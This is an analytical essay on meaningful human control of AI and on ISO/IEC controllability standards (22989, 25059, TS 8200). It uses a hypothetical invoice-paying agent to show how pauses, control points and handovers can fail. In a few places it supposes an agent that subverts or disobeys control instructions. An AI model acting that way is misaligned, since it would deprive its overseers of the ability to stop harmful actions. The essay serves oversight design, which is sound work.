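Engineers can't do much with an instruction to track moral reasons, so *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties that designers can work towards. Their group, which included engineers, philosophers and designers, brainstormed ways of satisfying tracking and tracing and sorted the ideas into these properties. They then discussed the properties using two scenarios, a car that drives itself under a driver's supervision and software that scores recorded job interviews.

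Carmakers use the term "operational design domain" for the roads, weather and traffic in which a car's automation can work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want a system to also have an explicit "moral operational design domain", which sets out where it ought to work. Their simplest example is a hammer, which can be used as a weapon but ought to be used for driving nails.

People and AI also need compatible representations, roughly meaning that their pictures of the situation and of each other have to fit together. The car in the scenario does badly on this requirement because its maker's advertising stresses how much it can do alone, while its design depends on an alert driver and it doesn't monitor the driver's alertness.

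A person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. Some interview software, for example, rates candidates on their facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice, and gives the employer a score without an explanation. If a recruiter had to answer for a discriminatory rejection, they would be responsible for something they had no means of detecting.

Finally, explicit links should connect the AI's actions to those of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. In the scenario, the employer sets a pass mark and the software automatically lists the successful candidates, so a rejected candidate may not find anyone who decided to reject them. The company could create a link by having a named recruiter approve each rejection. But if the recruiter still saw only a score, responsibility and ability would be as badly matched as before.

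These properties are a sensible checklist for finding faults in a design. But they came from brainstorming rather than from a test of whether systems that have them do less harm or leave fewer responsibility gaps.

### A framework for whole organisations

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, tried to combine earlier attempts in a form that would suit any autonomous system. He compared work on weapons, self-driving cars and healthcare with related ideas, such as certification and the right to contest a machine's decision, and derived nine principles. They include tracking, tracing and redundancy. He says the earlier theory lacked redundancy, meaning backups for when something fails.

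The framework sorts the people and things that can influence a system into three levels. The closest level contains the user, the technology and any remote supervisor. The next contains designers, trainers and the immediate surroundings, and the furthest contains government, regulators and society at large. For each, an organisation should ask what control they have, whether they know enough to use it and how they could get better at it. Users and learning machines can improve through experience, while people further away can improve the system deliberately by changing the software, the training or the law.

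Calvert sketches how a hospital could apply this to diagnostic software. The hospital would first settle whether it, the doctor or the supplier has final responsibility for a diagnosis. It would then decide where a doctor must approve the result before treatment, and have the software alert staff when its confidence is low. Doctors, regulators and patient groups would help revise the arrangement.

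This is useful for tracing, because it makes an organisation write down who can do what. Calvert concedes that tracking is harder to capture and leaves its technical design outside his scope. He is also rather optimistic about experience. A user who has seen a machine get a thousand cases right may well understand it better, but may also stop checking.

### Too many meanings and too many purposes

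Critics complain that meaningful human control can mean almost anything. "Meaningful" may describe the person, so that only someone with medical training could control software that reads X-rays. It may also describe the control, or the things people want to decide for themselves, such as what is beautiful or good. The human could be a designer, an operator, a government or somebody the system affects. For example, a cyclist at a junction makes eye contact with a driver to check that the driver has seen them. The cyclist loses this bit of control if the car drives itself, however well the person inside supervises. The things to control range from the training data to the places where the system may operate.

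Calvert answers that this breadth is a strength because narrower concepts leave things out. That is reasonable for a designer who uses all the meanings as a checklist, as at least some of the critics want. But it is a poor answer when a company advertises its product as being under meaningful human control, because the company can pick whichever meaning is cheapest to meet. Tracking and tracing partly avoid this problem because they are defined, but they cover only some of what meaningful human control can mean. A car could track the cyclist's interest in staying alive without giving the cyclist any control.

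A related objection is that people want human control for different purposes, which call for different arrangements. If the purpose is safety, a company should put a person wherever tests show that this reduces errors, and there may be no such place. If the purpose is responsibility, the company can choose more freely where to put the person, provided that everyone knows who the person is and the person knows enough to answer for the result. People who think that letting a machine decide on someone's death insults human dignity want a person to make the final decision. If the purpose is consent or fair procedure, the people affected need to understand a decision well enough to challenge it. Some institutions may only want to appear in control so that the public trusts them.

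Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly answer this by saying that the relevant reasons depend on the context. If dignity is a good reason for a person to take the final decision, a system that tracks reasons will leave it to a person. But they offer no way to rank the purposes when they conflict. Suppose the invoice agent makes fewer mistakes alone than it does with an employee approving payments. Safety would favour removing the employee, while responsibility might favour keeping them. The company has to decide what the approval is for before it can judge how well it works.

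### Checking what a learned system responds to

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to reasons. This is hard to show for software that has learned its behaviour from examples. The program that used snow to identify wolves would have passed any test in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Tracking concerns what a system would do even in situations that may never have arisen, and testers can try only some of these.

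The two philosophers say that a probabilistic system can still qualify, and that people may need to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose. But a threshold limits only the number of errors, whatever their cause. An invoice agent that is right 99.9 per cent of the time still makes about two wrong payments a day. The company can probably tolerate these if they are random, but if they all come from one kind of forged invoice that the agent can't recognise, the agent is failing to track the reason the company cares about, and fraudsters will send more of those invoices.

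In 2019, it also seemed doubtful that machines could recognise reasons at all. This is less of a worry now that language models can read a contract and a delivery note and explain why a bill shouldn't be paid. But the explanation doesn't prove that the model would refuse to pay the next such bill. Work on the problem continues at Delft, including a dissertation by Suryana (2026), *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*.

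Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply, more convincingly, that the condition applies to the whole system and not just to the learned program within it. People, rules and physical barriers can supply the responsiveness that the program lacks. The invoice company could have its bank reject any payment to an account that isn't on an approved list. An inspector could then confirm in an afternoon, without looking inside the agent, that it can't pay an unlisted account. The block wouldn't stop false bills from suppliers on the list, so the company would still depend on what the agent has learned, or on somebody checking, to catch those.

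## The first ISO/IEC definitions of controllability, 2020 to 2023

ISO and IEC came to define controllability as the ability to intervene in the system itself. The bank's list of approved accounts would stop some bad payments without intervening in the invoice agent, which would keep sending orders for the bank to reject. SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, developed the idea in a technical report in 2020, a vocabulary in 2022 and a quality model in 2023.

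### Taking over from the machine

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 24028 surveys what might make AI trustworthy. It describes controllability as a property that helps establish trust and that a maker can achieve by giving an operator a way to take over control from the AI system. According to a later specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), the report does not define the term.

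ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2023) summarises the report's doubts about testing, which help explain the link with trust. Existing software standards didn't deal well enough with systems that depend on data and are hard to predict, and conventional tests may not always show whether such a system achieves its intended result. If testing can't show whether a system will behave well, it is reasonable to want someone who can step in when it doesn't.

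But taking over demands more than most ways of stepping in. The employee in charge of the invoice agent can pause it in a moment, whereas taking over would mean making 2,000 payments a day by hand, which one person probably couldn't do.

### The 2022 definition

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the vocabulary standard numbered 22989, supplied the missing definition. It defines controllability as a property of an AI system that lets a human or another external agent intervene in how the system functions. Unlike most standards, ISO/IEC 22989 is free, so anyone can look up its terms.

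The definition treats controllability as a property of the system, so an engineer can establish it by examining the system alone. The definition also sets no minimum level of control. An agent that obeys only a stop command qualifies, as does one whose operator can hold a single payment, lower a spending limit or rewrite the instructions.

Since the external agent can be a program, the company could install a monitor that halts the invoice agent whenever it spends more than €500,000 in an hour. The invoice agent would then be controllable even if no employee could stop it. The external agent can also be part of the controllable AI system itself. ISO/IEC TS 8200 treats such a system as two joined systems, one that does the AI work and one that does the controlling, and counts the second as the external agent. On this reading, the monitor could come from the same supplier as the invoice agent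 and run on the same computer, where a single fault might disable both.

"Intervene" is the least precise part of the definition because it doesn't specify speed or results. If the agent obeys a pause command only after finishing the day's batch of payments, the employee has intervened even though the money has already been sent. The word also doesn't limit who may intervene, so a thief who redirects the payments would count. TS 8200 later required controllers to be authorised, and made controllability depend on the system showing its state to the controller and carrying out the controller's instructions.

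A loose definition of controllability can be acceptable, since a factory robot and a chatbot need different kinds of stop command. But a standard that uses the term guarantees little unless it also sets a time limit or specifies who must be able to intervene.

### Automated, heteronomous and autonomous

ISO/IEC 22989 distinguishes "automated" from "autonomous", two words that people often use interchangeably. A system is automated if, under specified conditions, it functions without human intervention. It is autonomous only if it can also modify its "intended domain of use or goal" without external intervention, control or oversight. The opposite of autonomy is heteronomy, a philosophical term for being under someone else's rule. The standard uses it for a system "operating under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight".

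Under the ISO definition, a ship's gun that finds and fires at incoming missiles by itself is highly automated but not autonomous, because it can't give itself a new purpose. The same is probably true of most of the weapons that diplomats have discussed at the UN since 2014, so anyone who applied the ISO definition to those talks would conclude that they had little to do with autonomous weapons.

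EU machinery law defines "autonomous" differently. bidt's *autonomous systems*, an encyclopaedia entry from a Bavarian research institute, quotes the new rules, under which mobile machinery is autonomous if it has a mode in which all its essential safety functions work in its area of operation without an operator's permanent interaction. A driverless tractor ploughing a fenced field could therefore be autonomous in EU law but only automated in the ISO vocabulary. The entry objects that, under the EU wording, a tractor would stop being autonomous as soon as an essential safety function failed, though it would be more natural to call it unsafe. The ISO definition avoids this problem, but very few machines meet it.

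It also makes autonomy depend on how someone describes the system's purpose. Suppose the invoice agent starts negotiating discounts with suppliers without being asked. If the company described the agent's domain as "paying approved invoices", the agent has changed its domain and looks autonomous, but if the description was "managing supplier accounts", the agent has only found a new way to do its job. A vague description of intended use could therefore hide the kind of change that the definition is meant to identify.

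Autonomy describes what a system is capable of, while heteronomy describes the conditions it operates under, so the two are not exact opposites. A space probe whose radio has failed carries on with its programme and can't choose a new goal, so it isn't autonomous, but it is hard to call it heteronomous when nobody can intervene any more. Conversely, an experimental agent might be capable of choosing its own goals while supervised by a researcher who can halt it at any moment. TS 8200 describes heteronomous systems as ranging from no external control to direct control, which would include the probe but stretches the 2022 wording.

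### The levels of automation

ISO/IEC 22989 sets out a scale from a machine that does nothing by itself to one that needs no help. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI and ways to manage them, reproduces six levels, with names similar to those carmakers use for self-driving. The right-hand column applies the levels to paying invoices.

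| Level | What the system does | Paying invoices |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | The operator fully controls it | An employee enters every payment |
| Assistance | It assists an operator | Software fills in the form and the employee checks and sends it |
| Partial automation | Some sub-functions run by themselves, but an external agent keeps control of the system | Software matches invoices to deliveries and the employee decides what to pay |
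| Conditional automation | It performs a specific task for a sustained period, with an external agent ready to take over | The agent pays while an employee stands by for cases it can't handle |
| High automation | It performs parts of its mission without external intervention | The agent pays domestic suppliers by itself and staff pay the rest |
| Full automation | It can perform its whole mission without external intervention | The agent pays every supplier |

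A system that could change its own goal or domain would go beyond all six.

The scale describes how much help a system needs, not how much interference it allows. A fully automated system can finish its mission without intervention, but it may still stop when someone tells it to. The invoice agent is at or near full automation, yet its employee can pause it at any time. At the other end of the scale, a simple tool that assists an operator may be impossible to interrupt once it has started a calculation. So a system's level of automation doesn't show whether people can control it.

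The human's job changes with the level of automation. Under partial automation, the employee takes part in every payment and will probably notice if something looks odd. Under conditional automation, they have to be ready to take over work they haven't been doing, which requires an alert and enough time to understand the problem. The description of full automation doesn't imply that anyone is watching.

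A system can also be at different levels of automation with respect to different supervisors. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* treats the levels as degrees of supervision, which apply whether the supervisor is a person or a program. A simple rule-based program might assist an AI system all the time, while a person takes over only if the system fails. The invoice agent, for example, could have a program that checks every account number and an employee whom the agent contacts twice a month. Anyone who quotes a level of automation should therefore specify whose involvement it measures.

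### What the neighbouring properties give a controller

Controllability is one of eight aspects of trustworthiness that have their own subclauses in ISO/IEC 22989. The others are robustness, reliability, resilience, explainability, predictability, transparency, and bias and fairness. Most of these others affect whether a person who can intervene will need to, and whether they will do so at the right moment.

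The 2023 quality model defines transparency as the degree to which stakeholders receive appropriate information about the system, such as its functions, training data or logs. A good log shows the employee which invoices the agent paid yesterday and which rules it applied. But a maker can also provide transparency through a manual written a year ago, which would not show the employee what the agent is doing this morning.

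Explainability is narrower and concerns expressing the main factors behind a result in a form people can understand. If the agent reports that it paid an unusually large bill because the invoice matched a signed contract, the employee can check the contract. Without that explanation, the employee might notice the large bill but would have to repeat the agent's work to judge whether the payment was right.

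A predictable system lets people form dependable expectations about its output. Someone who knows roughly what the agent will do with a foreign-currency invoice can decide beforehand whether to let it try. Systems that keep learning in use are harder to predict. The quality model ISO/IEC 25059 warns that they may give different results for the same inputs at different times, so an employee's past experience with the agent may be a poor guide to what it does later.

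Reliability means that a system consistently behaves as intended. ISO/IEC 25059 defines robustness as the degree to which a system keeps giving correct results in any circumstances, including when its inputs are biased or hostile. Both reduce how often anyone has to step in, which helps when one person is responsible for 2,000 payments, but neither helps that person when the agent does fail.

Robustness and resilience can work against control if designers are careless. ISO/IEC 25059 includes "external interference" among the circumstances a robust system should withstand, but an instruction to stop also comes from outside the system, so designers have to separate interference from authorised commands. Resilience, the ability to recover quickly after an incident, raises the same problem. Many companies run a service that restarts any program that crashes. If the employee stops the invoice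 agent because it is paying a fraudster, that service may restart the agent within seconds unless someone has configured the service to recognise a deliberate stop.

Controllability is still necessary, because a perfectly transparent agent could show the employee every bad payment as it happened without giving them a way to prevent the next one. An opaque agent with an off switch is arguably safer, since the employee can at least turn it off when the bank reports a bad payment.

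### The American list

The best-known American list of characteristics of trustworthy AI doesn't include controllability. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published it in January 2023 in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The seven characteristics are valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed.

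NIST also covers intervention. Its discussion of safety mentions the ability to shut down or modify a system that departs from its expected behaviour. NIST also asks organisations to have ways of deactivating such systems and to assign responsibility for using them. Assigning responsibility makes the framework more demanding than the ISO definition in one respect. But since intervention is only one item under safety and risk management, a buyer who works down the seven headings could miss it. ISO treats it as a separate, named quality, which is easier to ask a supplier about.

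### User controllability and intervenability

ISO/IEC 25059 made controllability something a company could try to measure. It extends ISO/IEC 25010, an older standard on software quality, to AI systems, to provide consistent terms for specifying, measuring and evaluating their quality. The 2022 vocabulary treats controllability as a property, while the quality model treats it as a matter of degree, so one product can be more controllable than another.

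ISO/IEC 25059 has two terms where ISO/IEC 22989 has one. User controllability is the degree to which a user can "appropriately intervene" in the system's operation in time. Intervenability is the degree to which an operator can intervene in time "to prevent harm or hazard". Because both definitions include time, an agent that finishes its batch before pausing would now score badly. Neither sets a limit in seconds, which is sensible because systems differ so much. A company buying an invoice agent could write its own limit into the contract.

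ISO/IEC 25059 only partly explains why it includes both user controllability and intervenability. It classes user controllability under usability, and says that more controllability helps where unexpected behaviour can't be ruled out and may have bad consequences. It calls intervenability "more fundamental" than operability, an established software term for how easy a system is to operate and control, with an emphasis on the user interface. Intervenability depends on being able to observe the system's state and move it from an unsafe state to a safe one. TS 8200 says that user controllability in 25059 is mainly about the interface, whereas its own notion of controllability is about the functions that make control possible.

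This distinction is useful because a product can do well on one quality and badly on the other. Suppose the invoice agent has an excellent dashboard on which the employee can hold, edit and reorder payments, but the dashboard freezes whenever the agent gets stuck in a loop and pays the same bill repeatedly. User controllability is high in normal operation, but intervenability is low because the dashboard fails when the employee needs to stop the agent. An agent with no dashboard, but with bank credentials that the IT department can revoke in a second, has low user controllability and high intervenability, since it is awkward to use but the company can limit the damage. A single score for controllability would probably hide this difference.

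The formal definition of user controllability refers to a user who intervenes appropriately, but the clause explaining it refers to "a human or another external agent" and omits the word "appropriately". A monitoring program would fit the explanation but perhaps not the definition. The same clause cites clause 5.12 of ISO/IEC 22989 for the general concept of controllability, but in the published vocabulary that clause contains examples of machine-learning algorithms, such as decision trees. The correct reference is 5.15.5, which the clause on intervenability cites.

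Neither term covers people who are affected by the agent's decisions but don't use or operate it. If the agent wrongly refuses a supplier's bill, the supplier may have no way of getting the decision changed, even though the agent could score perfectly on both qualities. The standard mentions "human control of technology" elsewhere, in a note to a separate quality called societal and ethical risk mitigation, as part of a long list that includes privacy, labour practices and the rule of law. The note doesn't explain what such control would involve.

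Researchers in human-centred AI have since used "intervenability" for something broader. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that existing descriptions of controllability give too little guidance on designing human-AI interaction. Designers usually try to reduce how much users of an AI system have to do, so it makes little sense to expect those users to direct it throughout. According to the paper, people should be able to intervene without having to monitor the system in detail or correct it routinely. The paper also presents intervention as a way to learn about the system. An employee who changes one of an AI agent's rules and watches what happens may find out how far to trust the agent, even if nothing was wrong.

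The ISO definition of intervenability doesn't cover experimenting with a system, because it concerns only preventing harm. The definition of user controllability could cover it if "appropriately" includes experiments, but the standard doesn't explain the word. Experimenting with a payment system would also need some protection, such as a test account, so that the employee doesn't use the company's money to learn.

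### Adoption and amendment

CEN approved the 2022 vocabulary unchanged as a European standard in June 2023. BSI's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), the British edition, lists 34 countries whose standards bodies had to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. This spread the definitions widely but didn't give them the legal effect of a harmonised standard, which requires a reference to the standard in the Official Journal.

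The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 22989 was still current in mid-2026, although the British Standards Institution's catalogue listed it as under review. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1* (ISO/IEC, 2025), a draft amendment on generative AI, proposes definitions for terms such as "large language model", "foundation model" and "prompt". It doesn't change the trustworthiness definitions or the passages on autonomy, heteronomy and automation. Voting on the draft closed in November 2025, and the catalogue entry for the European version gives a publication date of March 2027. The committee registered Amendment 2 in October 2025, but its title doesn't indicate its subject.

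Leaving the definition of controllability unchanged is defensible, since a stop command means much the same for a language model as for any other program. The definition of autonomy may need revising sooner. An agent built on a language model can do tasks its maker never listed, and the draft defines a foundation model as suited, or readily adaptable, to a wide range of tasks. If a system's intended domain includes nearly everything, it is hard to tell when the system has left it.

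The draft adds a short passage on AI alignment, which it describes as the endeavour of ensuring that a system's use and outcomes fit human values and expectations. This is the closest the vocabulary comes to the philosophers' idea of tracking, but tracking is a condition that a system either meets or fails, whereas a company can engage in an endeavour without succeeding. The passage would go into the clause on societal impact, three clauses after the one on controllability, and it doesn't connect alignment to controllability.

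## ISO/IEC TS 8200 of 2024: states, control points and transfer of control

The 2022 definition of controllability requires that someone can intervene in an AI system, but it does not specify what an intervention consists of. ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in April 2024, models an AI system as being in one of several states at any moment, such as working or suspended. A controller intervenes by moving the system from one state to another.

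The ISO/IEC project dates from August 2021. ISO/IEC's proposal for it gave the opacity of deep neural networks as a reason.

ISO/IEC charges 159 Swiss francs for the 34-page document. A free sample contains the definitions, the overview and the start of clause 6, and the table of contents shows what the remaining clauses cover. The Gulf standards body approved the ISO/IEC text as a regional standard in October 2025, and Canada's CSA has adopted the first edition. A preliminary Russian standard, Ростехрегулирование's *Управляемость автоматизированных систем искусственного интеллекта* (2023), expires on 1 January 2027. It is based on an earlier committee draft, so Russian companies may be working from wording that ISO and IEC have since changed.

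### Safe and unsafe states

A system state is a stage of a system's operation. Engineers recognise it by the system's internal parameters, such as the number of payments in a queue, and by what they can observe from outside. A running program has too many combinations of parameter values to list, so designers group them into a few named states, much as a doctor sorts temperatures into "normal" and "feverish".

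The specification recommends that designers choose states that:

- mean something in the work the system does;
- last long enough for people to test them and act on them;
- are visible to qualified people, for instance through logs;
- have defined operations that lead into them.

A state in which the invoice agent spends 20 milliseconds checking an account number would fail the second recommendation, because nobody could intervene in that time. The last recommendation is hard to apply to failures because no designer provides an operation for entering a crash, although a tester can cause one by unplugging a network cable.

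A safe state does not involve or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state, including any uncertain state, is unsafe.

The definition is very strict if read literally. A suspended invoice agent sends no money to fraudsters, but it also leaves bills unpaid, and after a few weeks the company will owe late fees. Designers would probably have to add a time limit, for example by calling suspension safe for one day.

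A system can be in a safe state and still fail to work properly. In ISO/IEC's example, an AI system that blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant won't repay has failed, but it hasn't necessarily entered an unsafe state. A bank would probably agree, but the applicant, who may have lost a house because of the refusal, has suffered an unwanted consequence. The definition doesn't specify whose wishes count. The European Commission's researchers found the same difficulty with the word "risk" in international standards.

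### The invoice agent as a state machine

A finite state machine is a model with a limited number of states and transitions between them. A ticket barrier, for example, stays locked until someone inserts a ticket, then stays open until someone walks through. The invoice agent could work similarly if it collected invoices into a daily batch and the employee approved each batch as a whole.

| State | What the agent does | What ends the state |
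|---|---|---|
| Idle | Waits for invoices | Invoices arrive, and it starts preparing |
| Preparing | Matches invoices to contracts and deliveries and draws up a batch | The batch is complete, and it asks for approval |
| Awaiting approval | Holds the batch | The employee approves the batch, and it starts paying, or rejects it, and it goes back to preparing |
| Paying | Sends four payments a minute | The batch runs out, and it becomes idle, or the employee pauses it |
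| Suspended | Sends nothing and keeps its place in the batch | The employee resumes the batch or cancels it |
| Out of control | Can't receive or carry out instructions | Something from outside, such as an engineer restarting the server |

At four payments a minute, a batch of 2,000 takes eight hours and twenty minutes, so the agent spends most of the working day in the paying state.

ISO/IEC TS 8200 lists three kinds of action that can cause a transition. A controller can give an instruction, as when the employee approves a batch. The system can change state by itself when a condition is met, as when the batch runs out. An outside event, such as a power cut, can force the system into a new state.

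Some conditions are necessary for a transition and others are sufficient. Approval is necessary for payment but not sufficient, since the company's account might be empty. A pause command should be sufficient to pause the agent, whatever else is happening. If the agent has to finish an exchange with the bank first, a lost connection could prevent it from ever pausing, and a designer who tests the pause button only when the network is working won't discover the problem.

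Once something triggers a transition, the system starts the internal operations it needs. It may then take time to adapt to its surroundings, as a car's stability system does when the car speeds up. After a pause, the invoice agent might need a few seconds to determine which payments the bank has accepted. The employee shouldn't rely on the number on the screen until the agent has finished.

When a transition fails, the specification suggests that the system can return to its original state and either try again or stay there. This is sensible if the agent fails to start a batch, but not if it fails to pause, because in its original state the agent sends money. A failed pause needs a different fallback, such as cutting the connection to the bank.

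The table also assumes that the designers have thought of every state. The specification says they can't do this for deep learning, because nobody can fully determine in advance what such a model may produce. An invoice agent that runs on a language model might start emailing a supplier to dispute a bill while its screen shows "preparing". The label would be accurate but incomplete, and it would give the employee no reason to intervene.

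### Control points and what they are for

A control point is a part of a system's interface where a controller can apply a control. It can be a switch, a software function or a component that receives signals. The invoice agent's control points include the buttons for approving and rejecting a batch and those for pausing, resuming and cancelling.

Revoking the agent's bank credentials is a less obvious case. The credentials exist so that the agent can log in, but the specification lets controllers use ordinary functions for control as well as purpose-built ones. It is harder to decide where the system ends. If the agent keeps its credentials in its own store, deleting them there acts on the system. If the employee phones the bank to cancel them, the agent is unchanged and keeps trying to pay. Both actions stop the payments, but only the first clearly uses a control point of the agent.

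In TS 8200, "span of control" means the subset of control points that a controller can use for a specific purpose, not the number of people who report to a manager. The reject button is enough for a doubtful batch, but the span for a fraud in progress should include the pause button and, in case that fails, the credentials.

Under the specification, control is effective if it serves its purpose with acceptable side effects, uses the correct span and works as intended. Suppose the employee revokes the credentials because of one doubtful bill. The payments stop as intended, but every other supplier also has to wait, so this would probably not count as effective control.

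The word "control" means different things in different standards, which can mislead buyers. In TS 8200, it means monitoring a system's output, comparing it with what someone expected and correcting the difference. In ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on managing AI risk, it means an organisation's ability to influence or restrict activities that create risk. A company can have many controls in this second sense and still be unable to control its AI system. For example, a rule that two managers must sign every large contract is a control, but it gives nobody a way to stop the invoice agent.

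### Handing over control

Suppose the employee goes home at two o'clock and a colleague takes over for the rest of the batch. TS 8200 uses "disengagement of control" for the employee giving up the control points, "engagement" for the colleague taking them over, and "transfer of control" for the two together. The handover itself involves no instruction to the agent, which keeps making payments.

The order of the steps matters. If the employee logs out before the colleague takes over, nobody can pause the agent until the colleague does. If both have the control points at once, the colleague may resume a batch that the employee has just paused for good reason. Under the specification, engagement can include a confirmation. Pilots confirm aloud when one of them takes over the aircraft. Payment software could keep the first person in charge until the second has confirmed.

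A handover also creates uncertainty, which the specification recognises in both the AI system and the controller. The colleague may not know why the employee rejected the morning's first batch, and the agent may be halfway through a transition. Clause 6.8 covers uncertainty during transfer. Clause 6.11, headed "Collaborative control", presumably covers several controllers sharing one system.

The idea of transfer changed as the committee worked on the text. In ISO/IEC's proposal, an intervention called for a transfer of control "between an AI system and a human or another external agent", as if the system controlled itself until somebody took over. The published document assumes instead that an AI system never controls itself, and it defines a transfer as a change of controller. This is tidier, but it fits some ordinary cases badly. If the agent prepares its batch overnight with nobody logged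 in and no program watching it, the employee who logs in at eight takes over the control points even though there was no previous controller.

### What a pause costs

The cost of control consists of the resources a controller uses for it, including time, energy and materials, and the effects of control on the outside world. The invoice agent sends four payments a minute. If it takes 45 seconds to carry out a pause command, three payments (4 × 45/60) go out after the command and are part of the cost of the pause.

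The specification warns that some side effects of a transition are irreversible and mentions material processing and manufacturing, where a machine can't undo a cut in a sheet of steel. Payments seem to belong in the same category, because a company may never recover money sent to a fraudster.

Part of the delay is hard to avoid, because a payment should be atomic, meaning that the system either completes it or doesn't perform it at all. If the agent stopped halfway through, the company's records might show that it had paid a supplier who never received the money. If the agent sends payments one at a time, each takes 15 seconds. An agent that finished its current payment and then stopped would send one payment after the command, so the other two result from a slow design.

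*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) similarly argues that, for agents in general, how well an interruption works depends partly on what happens to actions that are in progress or have just finished. The agent might abort them, complete the current step or undo what it has done. A buyer should therefore ask how much the agent can do before it stops, as well as how long it takes to stop. An agent making 400 payments a minute would make 300 in the same 45 seconds.

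The employee may also be slow to notice the problem. If noticing it takes 20 minutes, 80 payments will go out before the command. These hardly count as a cost of control, since they come from its absence, but they matter more than the other three. Eliminating the 45-second delay would prevent three payments, while noticing the problem one minute earlier would prevent four.

The original proposal included the claim that the cost of transferring control determines how effective controllability is. The published introduction omits this claim and mentions only that stakeholders can consider the cost. Dropping it was sensible, because a fast, low-cost handover is of little use if the new controller can't stop what needs to be stopped. The specification covers the cost of control in clause 6.9 and the cost of transferring it in clause 6.10, and each clause has a part on estimating that cost.

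### The out of control state

A system is in an out of control state if it is unsafe and "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions". An agent that is paying a fraudster is unsafe, but it isn't out of control as long as the pause button would stop it. The word "feasible" excludes impossible instructions, so the agent isn't out of control merely because it can't recover money the fraudster has already withdrawn.

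The specification gives four examples of causes: communication interruption, "system defection", resource limitation and security. Given the other causes listed, "defection" almost certainly means a defect. For the invoice agent, the four causes might be a broken network link, a software fault, a full memory and an intruder who locks the employee out.

So none of the examples is a system that receives an instruction it could carry out but acts against it. The definition also fits this case poorly, because it describes a system that "cannot" comply. In safety engineering, however, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) includes agents that subvert control in its models of AI hazards.

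The omission may not matter much, since the list of causes is open and the committee could add to it. The specification also separates the AI from the part that controls it, which offers some protection. If the controlling part can cut off the bank connection by itself, the payments stop even if the agent would have disobeyed. But the specification's overview also doesn't exclude a design in which the controlling part only passes the pause command to the agent and displays its reply, so that stopping the payments depends on the agent.

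### The two conditions, requirements and tests

According to ISO/IEC TS 8200, developers can achieve controllability if the system meets two conditions:

- it can represent its states to a controller in such a way that the controller can control it;
- it can accept and execute the controller's instructions, and these cause state transitions.

The controller may learn the system's state by requesting values from it, receiving signals or watching what it physically does. An invoice agent with a working pause button but a blank screen would fail the first condition, while one that displayed every payment as it happened but had no buttons would fail the second.

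Whether a system meets the first condition depends on the controller. If the agent reports its state only through a log that grows by 300 lines a second, a monitoring program could read all of it, but the employee couldn't. The agent would then be controllable by the program but not by the employee. It therefore makes little sense for a supplier to call a product controllable without saying who or what is supposed to control it.

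The conditions are also not binding, because the definitions and the overview contain "should" and "can" but no "shall". The binding provisions are presumably in clause 7.2, "Requirements on controllability of AI systems", which has a general part and a part on continuous learning systems. Separate treatment makes sense because these systems keep changing during use, so a pause function that once worked may stop working. Clause 7.3, on controllability levels, suggests that the committee wanted to grade systems instead of just passing or failing them.

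Clause 8 covers a system's inception, design and development, with parts on architecture, training data and safety-critical systems. Clause 9 divides testing into verification and validation. In engineering, verification usually means checking that a product meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what people need. An invoice agent that paused within a specified 45 seconds would pass verification, but it could still fail validation if three more payments went out in that time and the company couldn't afford to lose them. The headings also distinguish functional tests of controllability, which normally check whether something works at all, from non-functional tests, which check qualities such as speed and reliability.

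### Kalman's controllability

Control engineers had a precise definition of controllability long before the AI committee took up the word. Around 1960, Rudolf Kalman defined a system as controllable if suitable inputs can steer it from any state to any other in a finite time. Definitions still vary by field. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a paper on driving cars remotely, gives both the engineers' definition and one from ergonomics, which requires that users keep control of an interface, including the speed and order of their interaction with it. The paper then adopts its own practical definition, under which a vehicle has lost controllability when nobody can still get it to a desired location by interacting with it.

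Kalman's idea comes with a test. Suppose n numbers describe the state of a system. Write them as a vector x, and let u be the input that a controller chooses at each step:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

The matrix A describes how the system changes by itself, and B describes how the input affects it. Applying the rule n times gives:

x(n) = Aⁿ x(0) + Aⁿ⁻¹B u(0) + … + AB u(n−2) + B u(n−1)

The controller cannot affect the first term. The other terms are combinations of the columns of B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B. The controller can therefore reach every state only if these columns point in n independent directions, meaning the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n. Taking more steps doesn't help, because they add no new directions.

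The following example is invented and doesn't come from Kalman or ISO/IEC. Two numbers describe a system's state, with A = diag(0.9, 1.1) and B = (1, 0). At each step, the first number shrinks by a tenth and the controller can add any amount to it. The second number grows by a tenth, and the controller can't affect it. AB is (0.9, 0), which points in the same direction as B, so the matrix [B, AB] has rank 1, but the system would need rank 2 to be controllable. If the second number starts at 1, it reaches about 2.6 after ten steps and 117 after fifty.

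This system can still meet both ISO conditions, because it can display both numbers to the controller and carry out every instruction about the first one, which changes its state. In an invoice agent, the first number might be the speed of payment, and the second might be an error in the supplier records that grows every night because the agent retrains on its own mistakes. The employee could see the error, but it would keep growing whatever speed they set.

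ISO and IEC partly address this. According to the overview, controllability also depends on whether the system can reach a specified target state, and stakeholders decide which states are acceptable. Developers should identify the targets during design and test the transitions to them. Much therefore depends on which targets they think to include. The example fails if the company's targets include keeping the error in the supplier records small, but passes if they cover only the speed of payment.

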